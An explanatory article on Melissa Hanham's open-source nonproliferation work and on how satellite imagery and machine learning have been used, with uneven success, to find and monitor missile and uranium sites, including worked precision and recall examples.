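# Melissa Hanham on machine learning for satellite-imagery analysis in nonproliferation monitoring

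## Who is Melissa Hanham, and what can commercial satellites show of missile activity?

Melissa Hanham studies nuclear and missile programmes through open-source analysis, which uses information that anyone can lawfully obtain. Much of the information used in this work comes from satellite images sold by private companies. During the 2010s, those companies began to photograph far more ground than analysts could look at, and Hanham and several co-authors became interested in searching the images with machine learning, software that learns to recognise patterns from data.

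According to the biography in the Stanley Center's *OSINT Ethics Workbook 2022* (2022), Hanham took degrees in international affairs at Johns Hopkins and Columbia, and worked in Seoul and Beijing for the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars. Her best-known work comes from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. The centre's list, *Melissa Hanham Articles*, covers a wide range of work. In one case, she and her colleagues used pictures of a North Korean institute to argue that the country could produce anthrax in military quantities. In another, CNS researchers concluded that Russia had altered photographs connected with the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine. *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (Hanham, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) records that the Ploughshares Fund,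 an American foundation concerned with nuclear weapons, gave her a grant partly for leading Geo4Nonpro, a website where invited experts annotated satellite images.

She then moved to One Earth Future, a peacebuilding foundation, where she directed Datayo, a software platform for compiling open-source data. She also became deputy director of its Open Nuclear Network, a programme that aims to lower the risk of nuclear use through error, uncertainty or misdirection. Open Nuclear Network announced that it would launch in Vienna on 10 March 2020, with Laura Rockwood as director. By 2022 Hanham was working independently, with an affiliation at Stanford, and had written the Stanley Center's workbook on the ethics of open-source research.

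By 2024 she had joined the US State Department. The Citadel's *OSINT Conference 2024 Guest Speakers* lists her as Melissa Ullom (Hanham is her maiden name) and as Senior Advisor for Verification and Compliance in the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. Her duties included the department's annual report to Congress on compliance with arms control agreements and the adoption of technologies for verifying treaties.

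### Sharp pictures of a little, coarse pictures of everything

Spatial resolution and revisit rate matter most when an analyst chooses a satellite. Spatial resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller figure means a sharper picture. Revisit rate is how often a satellite, or a group of them, photographs the same place.

Improving resolution usually reduces coverage. A camera records a limited number of pixels across its field of view, so making each pixel cover less ground narrows the strip it sees. In the mid-2010s, the SkySat satellites had a resolution of 80 to 90 centimetres and photographed a strip 8 kilometres wide, while Theia, a camera on the International Space Station, had a resolution of about 5 metres and photographed a strip about 50 kilometres wide. Both strips were roughly ten thousand pixels across. Sharper pictures also require bigger telescopes and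 more expensive satellites, so their owners tend to fly only a few.

Planet, a San Francisco company, uses many small satellites, called Doves, to cover a wide area. Early Doves weighed about 5 kilograms and carried laptop batteries but no propulsion system. Because each one was cheap, Planet could launch dozens at a time and space them along an orbit so that the Earth turned beneath a line of cameras. Together, the satellites photograph nearly all land every day at about 3 metres per pixel.

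The table shows how much detail an analyst gives up for that coverage. It lists the number of pixels filled by a truck 20 metres long and 3 metres wide, about the size of a large missile launcher.

| Resolution | Example | Pixels on the truck | What the satellites photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 3 m | Planet's Doves | 7 | nearly all land, daily |
| about 0.8 m | SkySat | 94 | chosen places |
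| about 0.3 m | WorldView-3 | 667 | chosen places |

Seven pixels are too few to identify a launcher, but a patch of scorched ground 60 metres across fills several hundred pixels even at 3 metres. Coarse daily images are therefore useful for detecting that something large has happened to a piece of ground, and on which day.

### What the 2016 Vienna report expected

Hanham was one of five authors of *Emerging Satellites for Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Verification* (Patton, Lewis and colleagues, 2016), an early study of what the new satellites could do for arms control. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and CNS ran the project with British government money. The study used SkySat images and sharper ones from the company DigitalGlobe to follow two North Korean sites through 2015: the nuclear test site at Punggye-ri and the reactor and enrichment complex at Yongbyon.

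Their main proposal was to use the two kinds of image in sequence. Frequent images at about 0.8 metres would show that activity at a site had increased, and analysts would then order an image at 0.3 metres to identify it. At Yongbyon, for example, a SkySat image from 21 May 2015 showed vehicles at one end of the enrichment building. A WorldView image three days later showed that these were a large truck and some smaller white containers. The team still could not tell whether the containers held cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Elsewhere in the complex, SkySat showed a foundation being laid, but only the sharper satellite showed that the new structure was electrical.

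Patton and colleagues also expected archives to be very useful. If a group of satellites photographs everything, an analyst who learns of a suspicious building can go back and watch its construction. They suggested that such a record might have helped analysts identify Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and the reactor that Syria built at Al Kibar sooner and with more confidence. They also described obstacles. Summer cloud hid a new tunnel at Punggye-ri for months. Tracking deliveries at an enrichment plant would require pictures at least daily, which they thought would become affordable only once companies had launched many more satellites.

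The team knew both sites well before the study began, so the project tested how well satellites help people monitor a known site. Finding an unknown site is much harder, and the 2015 observations provide little evidence of how well satellites help with that.

### Burned grass near Kusong

The clearest example of daily images proving useful is the analysis of two North Korean missile tests near the city of Kusong. According to the Middlebury Institute, Jeffrey Lewis, who directed the East Asia programme at CNS, and colleagues including Hanham, Catherine Dill and David Schmerler located the launch points at an airbase. Planet had photographed the suspected site on the days after each test. The analysts downloaded the images and worked with the company on the near-infrared band, which lies just beyond visible red light.

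Healthy plants look bright in near infrared because their chlorophyll absorbs hardly any of it, though it absorbs most red light to power photosynthesis. The near infrared light scatters between the leaf's cells and air spaces, and much of it comes back out. Fire destroys this structure and leaves char, which is dark in both bands. Scorched grass may pass for bare soil or shadow in an ordinary colour photograph, but in near infrared it appears as a dark patch among bright vegetation.

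A standard formula, the normalised difference vegetation index, turns the contrast into a number:

NDVI = (near infrared − red) / (near infrared + red)

Suppose healthy grass reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light. Its score is 45/55, or about 0.82. If the same ground after a fire reflects 10% and 8%, the score drops to 2/18, or about 0.11. The CNS team examined the images by eye, displaying the near-infrared band as red, a technique called false colour, so living vegetation appeared bright red and the damage stood out.

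They found a burn scar for each test. Lewis took the large first scar as evidence that the first missile had "failed spectacularly", and the smaller second one as a sign that its successor had done much better. Frequent images made it possible to match each scar to its test, whereas a single picture taken weeks later would have shown both scars but not which came first.

A burn scar is good evidence of where a missile was launched and some evidence of how violently it burned or broke up near the ground, but it does not identify the missile. Lewis thought the tests might have involved the KN-08, a missile with enough range to reach Washington, and considered the possibility serious enough to warn the public, but he said the team could not be sure. The analysts also had a large advantage from the start, since they knew that tests had taken place and had a suspected site to examine.

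The method also works only where there are plants. At Shahrud, an Iranian site for testing missile motors, Hanham and colleagues looked for disturbed soil instead. They paired Planet's images with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud because the satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes. Radar images from 28 February and 22 March 2018 pointed to heavy vehicles, probably cranes, moving at night. Planet images taken soon afterwards showed the kind of soil disruption that a solid-fuel motor test leaves.

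### A turning radar at Korla

Satellite images can show signs of a missile test before it happens, as well as the burn scars left afterward. In frequent images of the Korla Missile Test Complex in north-western China, CNS researchers saw a large phased-array radar nearby rotate shortly before tests. China uses Korla to test hit-to-kill interceptors, which destroy an incoming missile by colliding with it, and the radar tracks these tests. The radar steers its beam electronically, but only across a limited arc, so its operators have to turn the whole face to watch a different part of the sky. Hanham and colleagues added that the radar's direction at the moment of interception helps an analyst work out what type of test China is conducting.

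This use of satellite images is more ambitious than the one at Kusong, because an early sign could serve as a warning, but the evidence for it is thinner. Hanham and colleagues counted five interceptor tests from Korla between January 2010 and February 2018, the first of them long before any company photographed the site daily. Their account does not give the number of tests for which they had pictures of the radar, or the number of times the radar turned and no test followed. Without the second figure, nobody can calculate how well the movement predicts a test.

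### More images than readers

In each of these cases, a few people examined a few places they already had reason to suspect. Searching a whole country would take many more people. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, and at 3 metres per pixel, 10 square kilometres fill roughly one computer screen. An analyst who spent one minute on each screen would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to get through one day's pictures of the country. By then Planet would have taken more than thirty new sets of pictures. Keeping up with every day's pictures, including weekends, would take 35 people working full time, and a minute is little time to compare a screen with the previous day's.

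The surplus of data has kept growing. *The future of Earth observation* (David, 2026) describes a glut of privately gathered data that researchers now use artificial intelligence to interpret. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors also have ever more nuclear sites to cover, and Scott Stewart, a data scientist at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described automation as "a hot topic of interest" for the agency.

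Patton and colleagues mentioned automation only briefly in 2016. In their list of benefits for monitoring nuclear tests, they wrote that images from a single type of sensor would make change detection and object-based classification more accurate.

Change detection means comparing images of one place from different dates to find what has changed. In the simplest version, software lines up two images so that matching pixels cover the same ground, corrects for differences in lighting, subtracts one image from the other and flags every pixel where the difference exceeds a set threshold. Using one type of sensor helps because different cameras record the same field in slightly different colours, which the subtraction would register as change. Snow, shadows and harvests also create differences between images, even with the same camera. A threshold low enough to catch faint burn scars also flags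 many ploughed fields, and a high one misses both.

Classification means sorting parts of an image into kinds. Unsupervised classification uses no labelled examples. It groups pixels with similar spectral signatures, the patterns of light that materials reflect at different wavelengths. It might divide an airfield into three groups that a person would then recognise as grass, tarmac and burned ground. In supervised classification, people first label examples, say a few hundred each of burn scars and patches of ordinary ground, and the software learns to tell the classes apart. Object-based classification joins neighbouring pixels into shapes before sorting them, so it can use size and outline as well as colour.

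Three terms describe how well such software performs. A false positive is a place the software flags that is not what the analyst is looking for. Recall is the share of real targets the software finds. Precision is the share of flagged places that are real targets.

An analyst might divide a region into 10,000 square tiles, ten of which contain a missile launch pad. If the software flags 40 tiles and eight of those have a pad, its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision is 8 out of 40, or 20%, and the other 32 flags are false positives. The software has still sorted 9,966 of the 10,000 tiles correctly. That accuracy of 99.7% sounds high but is of little use to the person who has to check the flags.

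Precision also depends on how rare the target is. If the same software searches 100,000 tiles that hold the same ten pads, with the same rate of mistakes on empty ground, it will flag about 320 empty tiles along with the eight that contain pads. Recall is still 80%, but precision falls to about 2%, and the analyst opens about forty false alarms for every launch pad found.

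## What did Hanham expect machine learning to do for analysts?

The fullest account of what Hanham and her colleagues expected is in *Eyes on U* (Liu, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019), which described how analysts could use satellites to monitor uranium mines and the mills that extract uranium from the ore. Hanham was the last of the eight authors and had already moved to One Earth Future. The paper doesn't identify who wrote which part, so the views in it belong to the whole group.

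It was the last of four CNS papers on the subject. The earlier ones set out general methods and applied them to North Korea, China, India and Pakistan, where the researchers located several possible covert mines and mills. Mining matters because a country's uranium supply helps analysts estimate how many weapons it could build. Governments often keep production secret, and even declared figures are hard for outsiders to verify. In some countries, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can ask for extra access when the figures are inconsistent, and Liu and colleagues thought satellite evidence could help them decide when to ask.

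### Two jobs for software

Liu and colleagues wanted software to monitor known mines and mills and flag significant change, so that analysts would look first at the busiest sites. They also wanted it to search images of the whole world for mines and mills that no government had declared.

Both jobs were meant to save time. If software could discard 98% of the screens in one day's pictures of North Korea, an analyst could check the rest in four hours instead of 200. This would help only if the discarded screens rarely contained a target.

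Searching the world for uranium mills is much harder than monitoring a known one. At a known mill, software can compare today's image with older ones of the same place, and the analyst already knows what the buildings are for. A global search requires a description that fits uranium mills in many countries but not the far more numerous factories, quarries and other mines.

### Pixels and objects

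In pixel-based classification, software sorts each pixel on its own. In object-based classification, it first joins pixels into patches, a step called segmentation.

Liu and colleagues confused pixel-based classification with object-based classification. They described the pixel-based method as a "bottom-up" process of segmentation, which starts from single pixels and examines their neighbours until a picture of the object forms. They cited a study of farmland, *A comparison of pixel-based and object-based image analysis* (Duro, Franklin and Dubé, 2011), that used the terms in the standard way. The software in that study started with patches one pixel in size, merged similar neighbours until further merging would have made the patches too mixed, and then classified the patches. This bottom-up merging is the first step of the object-based method. The mistake does little harm to the proposal,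 since Liu and colleagues preferred to classify groups of pixels.

A patch has properties that a single pixel lacks. Liu and colleagues singled out its mean value, which they called spectral behaviour, and its texture, or how much the values vary within it. Suppose the four pixels of a smooth patch, perhaps a still pond, all have a brightness of 100, while those of a speckled patch, perhaps a heap of broken rock, have 40, 160, 40 and 160. Both patches have a mean of 100, but the standard deviation is 0 for the smooth patch and 60 for the speckled one.

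The plan was to record both measures in several bands of light, combine them into a profile of a mine or mill, and search the world for areas with similar profiles. Liu and colleagues called the two measures "unique identifiers", which is too strong, because a waste pond and a farm reservoir can have the same brightness and texture. To learn what else distinguishes them, software needs examples of both.

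### Are object-based methods more accurate?

Liu and colleagues wrote that several studies had shown that object-based classification was likely to make change detection more accurate, and they cited Duro and colleagues. The citation is a poor fit because Duro and colleagues never tested change detection. They mapped six kinds of land cover along a river in Saskatchewan, using a single satellite image with 10-metre pixels.

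They compared the two methods carefully, using three learning algorithms. A decision tree sorts samples through a series of yes-or-no questions, a random forest uses the majority result from many such trees, and a support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates the classes. The table shows how each performed on 242 samples the team kept out of training.

| Algorithm | Pixel-based accuracy | Object-based accuracy | Extra samples correct with objects |
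|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 87.6% | 88.8% | 3 |
| Random forest | 89.7% | 93.4% | 9 |
| Support vector machine | 89.3% | 94.2% | 12 |

Duro and colleagues reported that none of these gaps was statistically significant and warned that 242 samples were too few to measure such small differences. The gap for the support vector machine must have been close to significant. Its pixel version made 26 mistakes and its object version 14, and under the test they used, that difference falls short of significance only if the two versions shared at most one mistake. Using objects may therefore still offer a modest advantage.

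Most of the earlier studies that Duro and colleagues reviewed also favoured objects, in one case by 83% to 46%. But many of those studies paired each method with a different algorithm, so grouping the pixels may not have caused the improvement. The most relevant evidence on change comes from *Comparison of pixel- and object-based classification in land cover change mapping* (2011), in which Dingle Robertson and King studied eastern Ontario between 1995 and 2005. They found no significant difference in accuracy between pixel- and object-based maps of a single date. But according to Duro and colleagues, a close visual check showed that the object-based maps depicted areas of change more accurately.

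Object-based mapping also takes more work. Duro and colleagues used 300 variables for the object-based maps and 15 for the pixel-based ones, and they chose the size of the patches partly by trial and error. At a uranium mill, patches large enough to capture a whole waste pond could merge the pond with a small guarded building next to it.

### A library of spectral signatures

Liu and colleagues had higher hopes for hyperspectral sensors, which record hundreds of narrow bands of light, while an ordinary satellite camera records about four. That detail might let an analyst identify the ground from its spectral signature.

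To make a signature, the analyst would outline an area of ground that is as uniform as possible, such as a pile of tailings, the waste left after milling. The analyst would then take several images of that area and average the readings in each band. Hyperion, the sensor that CNS used, had 220 bands, so each signature would be 220 numbers.

Liu and colleagues proposed collecting hundreds or thousands of these signatures and averaging them into a general one for uranium sites. Software would first correct each image for the angles of the sun and the satellite, and for light scattered by the air. The correction for scattered light would subtract the value of the image's darkest pixel from all the others, on the assumption that the ground there reflects almost nothing.

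They did not specify how software should decide that two signatures match. One common method treats each signature as an arrow with one coordinate for each band, and measures the angle between the arrows:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A patch of ground might reflect 20%, 30% and 40% of the light in three bands. In partial shade, the same ground might show 10%, 15% and 20%. The angle between these two signatures is zero because the proportions are identical. Ground that reflects 40%, 30% and 20% is as bright overall as the unshaded patch, but the angle between their signatures is about 30 degrees, which suggests a different material.

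Uranium occurs in sandstone, granite and other rocks, so a single signature averaged from many mines might not look much like any real mine.

CNS researchers tried to derive a general signature for uranium from Hyperion images of open-pit mines, which expose the most ground, but failed. Each Hyperion pixel was 30 metres wide, and the ore at many mines contains a kilogram of uranium or less per tonne, so nearly all the light in a pixel came from other minerals. Liu and colleagues concluded that the images were too coarse to yield a uranium signature.

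Later in the same paper, they wrote that Hyperion images had "shown promise" for filling a database of signatures. The two statements are compatible if the database describes the ponds, waste and bare rock around a mine rather than the uranium itself. However, the researchers reported no successful match of that kind. They hoped sharper sensors would solve the problem. Smaller pixels would help separate a waste pile from the soil beside it, but they would not increase the share of uranium in the ore.

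Suitable sensors were also scarce. NASA had retired Hyperion's satellite in 2017. DESIS, a German-American instrument launched to the International Space Station in 2018, had 235 bands but the same 30-metre resolution.

Thermal images, which can reveal whether a mill is running, were not much easier to get. Only three satellites supplied them to open-source analysts, at resolutions of 60 metres or coarser before processing. A South Korean satellite could produce them at 5.5 metres, but the country's government did not allow their sale. Progress in automating this work has been slow. Stanford HAI's seminar *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) was still subtitled "Early Approaches for Automating Imagery Analysis".

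Even a good thermal image can mislead. In a thermal image of a mine near Fuzhou, China, a steep hillside looked hot only because it faced south and caught the sun. The CNS researchers could discount the heat based on the shape of the land. Software that detects only heat would flag the hillside, probably on every sunny day.

### Copper mills and hidden mines

Uranium and copper producers use much of the same equipment, so their mills can look nearly identical from above. Liu and colleagues suggested looking for an electrowinning plant, a large building where an electric current draws dissolved metal out of a solution. Copper producers often have one, along with a dedicated power station, but uranium producers rarely do. Liu and colleagues therefore thought that finding such a plant could rule out uranium mining "with relatively high certainty".

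Their own illustration, a model of the electrowinning plant at Olympic Dam in Australia, shows the limits of the rule. The mine produces both copper and uranium, so software that rejected every site with such a plant would wrongly reject it. A government that wanted to hide uranium production could also recover uranium at a copper mine, which the rule would lead analysts to dismiss.

Liu and colleagues offered a clue that points towards uranium as well. Uranium mills often use ion exchange, in which small resin beads extract uranium from the solution, and producers of other metals seldom do. A building that houses ion-exchange equipment is therefore a strong sign of uranium, if an analyst can recognise it from above.

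Some mines have few recognisable features. In situ leaching mines pump a solution underground to dissolve the uranium, then bring the liquid back up through wells. They have no pit and little waste rock, and the processing plant may be elsewhere. Liu and colleagues advised analysts to look for boreholes, evaporation ponds, and roads or lines of trucks at places that otherwise seem idle. Software trained mostly on open pits would probably miss these mines, so its recall could be lowest for the sites that are easiest to conceal.

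In their discussion of machine learning, Liu and colleagues did not report training or testing a model for any of these ideas, and they gave no recall or precision figures. They based their view that the software had "clear potential" to find unknown mines on reasoning rather than results. They concluded that these technologies "do not replace traditional sources and techniques of analysis".

### Geo4Nonpro and the shortage of labels

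Before software can learn to tell a uranium mill from a copper mill, people have to give it labelled examples of both. Newer methods have the same requirement. Elliott, Shields and colleagues (2022), in *The Applicability of Explainable Convolutional Neural Networks to Detecting Facilities within the Nuclear Lifecycle*, chose a type of network that learns useful visual patterns during training. People still have to sort the training images, even though they don't have to select texture or brightness in advance.

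CNS had a possible source of labels in Geo4Nonpro, the website Hanham led. She did not present it as a machine-learning project at first. In *Announcing Geo4Nonpro!*, Hanham (2016) invited a "curated" crowd of experts to annotate satellite images, with a new set each month. She wanted rocket scientists, architects and hydrologists as well as policy specialists. A team inside CNS would analyse the same sites so she could see whether the crowd did better.

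CNS invited 526 experts, and 237 (45%) joined. In their 2018 report, Hanham and colleagues judged the sample too small for machine-learning programs that could automate the analysis. They were counting participants, but such programs are trained on labels, and some sites had very few. An image of a bombed weapons store at Homs in Syria received one pin, the platform's term for an annotation. At Barzah, another Syrian site, a single user who claimed to be in high school placed nearly 30. Users placed only a handful at Hamhung, where North Korea makes and tests solid-fuel rocket motors.

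Besides traffic being low, users preferred places in the news. They seemed to find missile sites easier than most because a launch pad or a gantry tower is large and distinctive. Near-infrared and radar images discouraged users, since few knew how to read them. After CNS posted a radar image of the Punggye-ri nuclear test site, Hanham added some pins herself to help newcomers, but no independent expert had annotated the image by the time of the report.

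The pins would also have needed a lot of work before software could use them. Each one marked a point and held whatever text the user typed. It did not show where a building ended, and two people might describe the same building in different words. Someone would have had to draw the outlines, sort the comments into a fixed list of classes and settle disagreements. Areas without pins were not useful as examples of empty ground either, because a missing pin could mean that nothing of interest was there or that nobody had looked. *Power of the People*, a paper on crowdsourcing for nuclear safeguards, likewise weighed the volume and speed of crowd work against doubts about its validity.

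More frequent satellite images do not fix this shortage. A hundred pictures of one mill can teach software how that mill looks in snow or at harvest time, but they add no examples of other mills. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Geo4Nonpro Project* (2020) lists 21 campaigns between 2016 and 2020, only two of which covered uranium mines.

Having few examples makes software hard to test as well as to train. If a program finds eight of ten mills it has not seen before, its measured recall is 80%, but with a test this small, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. An analyst would not know whether the program misses more than half of all mills or almost none.

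Between 2018 and 2020, CNS staff investigated how machine learning might use Geo4Nonpro's annotations, but their project page gives no results. The project's best-known discovery, a suspected uranium enrichment plant at Kangson in North Korea, came from people studying images. Geo4Nonpro closed in 2020, although CNS hoped to host it again.

Web and news searches found no public statement by Hanham about AI and satellite images since 2022, and she appears to have made none. The Carnegie Endowment's undated profile, *Melissa Hanham*, mentions satellite images, large data sets and 3D modelling but not AI. Her move to the State Department may partly explain the lack of statements, since officials are usually less free to comment than independent researchers. *Eyes on U* records what she and seven colleagues expected in January 2019, and her view may have changed since.

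## How well have automated searches for missile sites worked?

Two CNS projects used software to look for missile sites, one in Saudi Arabia and one in North Korea. Hanham had left CNS by January 2019, and the accounts of the projects do not name her or any other analyst, so they are evidence of what her former colleagues tried rather than of her own work.

Both accounts also promote a product. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*, an unsigned article written from CNS, recommends ENVI, a commercial image-analysis program. ENVI's vendor, NV5 Geospatial, advertised the article in a notice with the same title (2021). The descriptions of the North Korean project come from OmniSci, the company that supplied its database software. The successes may well be real, but people promoting a product have little reason to count its failures.

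### The missile plant at Dawadmi

In 2013 an analyst writing for the defence publisher Janes identified a missile base near Dawadmi in Saudi Arabia. CNS knew of the finding but gave the base low priority, so its analysts looked again only every few years, when a sharp image appeared for free on Google Earth. In 2018 they noticed major construction. CNS and Planet arranged for a SkySat satellite to photograph the site, and the analysts concluded that it was a Chinese-supplied factory for ballistic missiles. According to Trajectory Magazine, US officials confirmed in late 2019 that American intelligence agencies had reached the same conclusion.

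The article's author examined older images to see whether software could have given an earlier warning. The two images, from April 2013 and November 2014, were taken by Landsat 8, an American government satellite with a resolution of 30 metres. At that resolution, a factory hall measuring 30 by 60 metres fills two pixels, and even a trained analyst would see little difference between the images.

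An off-the-shelf change detector did no better, because it detected only changes in the shadows. Landsat passes over in mid-morning, when the sun at Dawadmi is about 60 degrees above the horizon in mid-April and about 40 in mid-November, so shadows in the second image were probably twice as long. The author wrote that "we've asked the wrong question" and did not blame the algorithm, which had compared the images as instructed.

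Unsupervised classification gave a much better result. ENVI divided the pixels of the 2013 image into 30 groups. Programs of this kind typically start with a trial signature for each group and assign each pixel to the closest one. They then replace each signature with the average of its group and repeat both steps until few pixels change groups. The CNS analysts had to look at the results to discover that group 30 contained most of the buildings, along with some disturbed earth.

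They then ran the same analysis on the 2014 image and found many more pixels in group 30. When they laid these pixels over a sharper Planet image, the pattern roughly matched the expansion of the site. The pattern missed some structures, but the author only wanted to know whether the place deserved a closer look.

The author already knew that the factory existed, could choose two dates on either side of its construction, and could check the 30 groups against a sharp image to find the useful one. The author doesn't report how often the procedure would have flagged harmless building work elsewhere. A new farm building or quarry could also have added pixels to group 30.

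The author argued that automatic alerts would have let CNS order a sharp image several years earlier. That is plausible for this site, because the construction was large and CNS already had the location. But CNS missed the construction mainly because nobody was looking, and one sharp image a year would have solved that problem too. Software's advantage is that it could monitor hundreds of low-priority places very cheaply.

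An alert would also have left the hardest question unanswered, since group 30 could show that someone was building but not what the buildings were for. Hanham described a similar limit in Open Nuclear Network's *Activity At 2nd North Korean Missile Site Indicates Possible Launch Preparations*. Planet's images showed that a train had left, but she could not tell whether it carried a civilian space rocket or an intercontinental missile.

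### New roads in the North Korean mountains

The North Korean project searched for unknown sites. CNS had found that the country often hides possible missile production sites at the ends of new mountain roads, according to OmniSci's *Finding Purposefully Hidden Sites with GPUs and ML*. Planet supplied a monthly map of road changes, made with machine learning at a resolution of 5 metres. The team combined this map with data on elevation, slope and topographic position.

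Slope is the ground's rise as a percentage of horizontal distance, so a track that climbs 20 metres over 100 metres has a slope of 20%. Topographic position is the height of a point minus the average height around it. A point at 400 metres where the surrounding land averages 550 metres scores −150 and is probably in a valley. A suitability model combines such measures to score every place in the country by how closely it resembles the kind of place an analyst is looking for.

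Fewer than 20 sites were known, too few for software to learn the right combination by itself. This shortage of labels was worse than Geo4Nonpro's. Analysts therefore studied the known sites, set the criteria partly by hand, and searched the rest of the country for places that met them. It is unclear who made those choices. OmniSci wrote in one description that "we" had chosen this method and credited CNS in another.

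The search produced hundreds of candidates, which CNS planned to explore further and then monitor. OmniSci called them "potential new sites" and did not report that anyone had confirmed one. Until someone checks them, the number of candidates measures only how many places met the search criteria. North Koreans also build mountain roads to reach mines, dams and forests, so many candidates were probably harmless.

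The project's recall is also unknown. The team could have set the criteria using 15 of the known sites and then checked whether the search found the others, but OmniSci mentioned no such test. Even a good score would have had limited value, because criteria drawn from known sites favour similar places. The search would miss a missile factory beside an old road in a city, for example.

Defense Daily's *Korean Satellite Analytics Company Launches Program Aimed At North Korean Ballistic Missiles* (2023) covered a project on North Korea's mobile missiles by the South Korean company SI Analytics, which planned to detect unusual activity in images from Planet and other suppliers. The article appeared when the project launched, so it is not evidence of how well the software performed.

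### Why good detectors raise so many false alarms

A list of hundreds of candidates does not mean that the North Korean search was badly designed, because precision falls when targets are rare. Some invented numbers show how far it can fall in a search of a whole country. Suppose the country fills 1,000,000 image tiles, 50 of which contain a missile site. A detector finds 95% of the real sites and wrongly flags 1% of the empty tiles:

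- real sites found: 0.95 × 50 ≈ 48
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,950 ≈ 10,000
- precision: 48 / 10,048 ≈ 0.5%

An analyst would open about 210 flagged tiles for each real site. Raising recall to 100% would barely help, since it would add only two or three sites. To make half the flags correct, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from one empty tile in 100 to about one in 21,000.

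A precision of 0.5% could still be useful. At a minute per tile, an analyst could check all the flagged tiles in about 170 hours, while checking the whole country would take more than 16,000 hours, or eight working years. The saving depends on the analyst staying alert through thousands of false alarms. Weekly searches would be harder to manage unless the software recorded which places the analyst had already dismissed.

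Developers can also run a second detector on only the flagged tiles. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 45 real sites and 100 false alarms would remain, raising precision to about 31%. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because the two detectors often make the same mistakes, such as flagging the same quarry as a missile site.

### Surface-to-air missile sites in China

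The best measurements come from the University of Missouri, where researchers searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. These sites are easier to recognise than a hidden missile factory. Many have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, and open sources list enough of them to train a detector.

In the team's first search, in 2017, three students with some experience of satellite images spent an average of 60 hours examining the area by eye. They found two sites missing from the published list the team had started with, bringing the known total to 16. The team then ran a neural network over the same area, and other people reviewed the roughly 2,100 places it proposed, taking an average of 42 minutes. Four newcomers to satellite images did about as well with this help as the more experienced students had without it.

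One real site never reached the reviewers. The network detected it with 99.999% confidence, but the next program discarded it as a lone detection, because real sites were expected to produce several that overlapped.

In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched the same area again with a newer network. They trained it on 101 Chinese sites outside the search area and on empty ground nearby. Its accuracy averaged 99.4% on examples kept out of training. In the search, it scanned 19.7 million overlapping squares and flagged only about one in 10,000, but after the software merged neighbouring flags, the list contained 16 real sites and 338 false alarms, a precision of 4.5%.

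To shorten the list, the team trained more networks to recognise parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. They ran these networks on sharper images of each candidate and combined the results. A quarry with a circular road might resemble a missile site from above, but it is unlikely to have launch vehicles.

| Search | Candidates | Real sites among them, out of 16 | Precision |
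|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | about 2,100 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 2020 network | 354 | 16 | 4.5% |
| 2020 network plus parts, keeping every real site | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| 2020 network plus parts, best balance of errors | 26 | 15 | 58% |

The real sites also moved up the list, from an average rank of 63 before the team added the parts to 16 afterwards with the best method. If all 16 sites were at the top, their average rank would be 8.5. An analyst with little time could therefore start at the top and find most of the sites quickly.

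The last two rows of the table probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of parts and methods and reported the ones that did best on these 16 sites, so some of their advantage may be luck. A fair test would apply the best combination to a new region. Sixteen sites are also too few to establish perfect recall, because finding all of them is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true recall as low as 79%.

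Cannaday and colleagues also estimated that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres if it scanned a half-metre-resolution image in small, overlapping squares. They warned that so many errors would tire analysts and turn them against the software.

### Nuclear complexes and unregistered mines

Published results for nuclear sites are less precise. In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline buildings, using images of well-known nuclear complexes. They reported that it extracted most of the structures they wanted, with "some false positives", and expected it to save analysts a lot of work. Their abstract gives no figure for either result.

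Outlining buildings at a known complex is also much easier than finding the complex, because nearly every image contains a target. It is still useful to inspectors. Larson and Laffite (2022), in *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery*, developed a system for the International Atomic Energy Agency that detects changes in infrastructure. Most earlier building detectors had been trained on images of cities and were harder to apply to nuclear sites because of the variety of buildings there.

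Better evidence that software can discover unknown sites comes from searches for common targets. *Mining and Tailings Dam Detection In Satellite Imagery Using Deep Learning* (2020) describes a search of free satellite images that found 263 unregistered mining sites, some of them on protected indigenous land. The search resembles the global search for undeclared mines that Liu and colleagues had proposed a year earlier, but it left out the difficult step of deciding which mines produce uranium. Mines leave large scars, and software can learn from thousands of them, so the result is weak evidence that software could find a country's few missile factories.

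### What newer models can do

When Liu and colleagues wrote in 2019, building a detector usually meant collecting many labelled images of the target. Analysts can now describe the target in words to a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. In *From YOLO to VLMs* (2025), Premarathna, Hewageegana and Garcia Andarcia compared six of these models with a conventional detector for finding wastewater plants in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The conventional detector was trained on 83,566 images, while the vision-language models received expert instructions to look for features such as round tanks and aeration basins and to watch for lookalikes. An analyst could write similar instructions for a missile factory without thousands of pictures of one.

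*Aperture* (2026) applies this approach to industrial facilities without any labelled images of them. The paper also identifies a weakness that matters for missile sites. When a model processes a large facility all at once, it can miss the small structures that reveal the facility's purpose, such as the thin flare stacks at an oil or gas plant. *Aperture* therefore looks for features at several scales.

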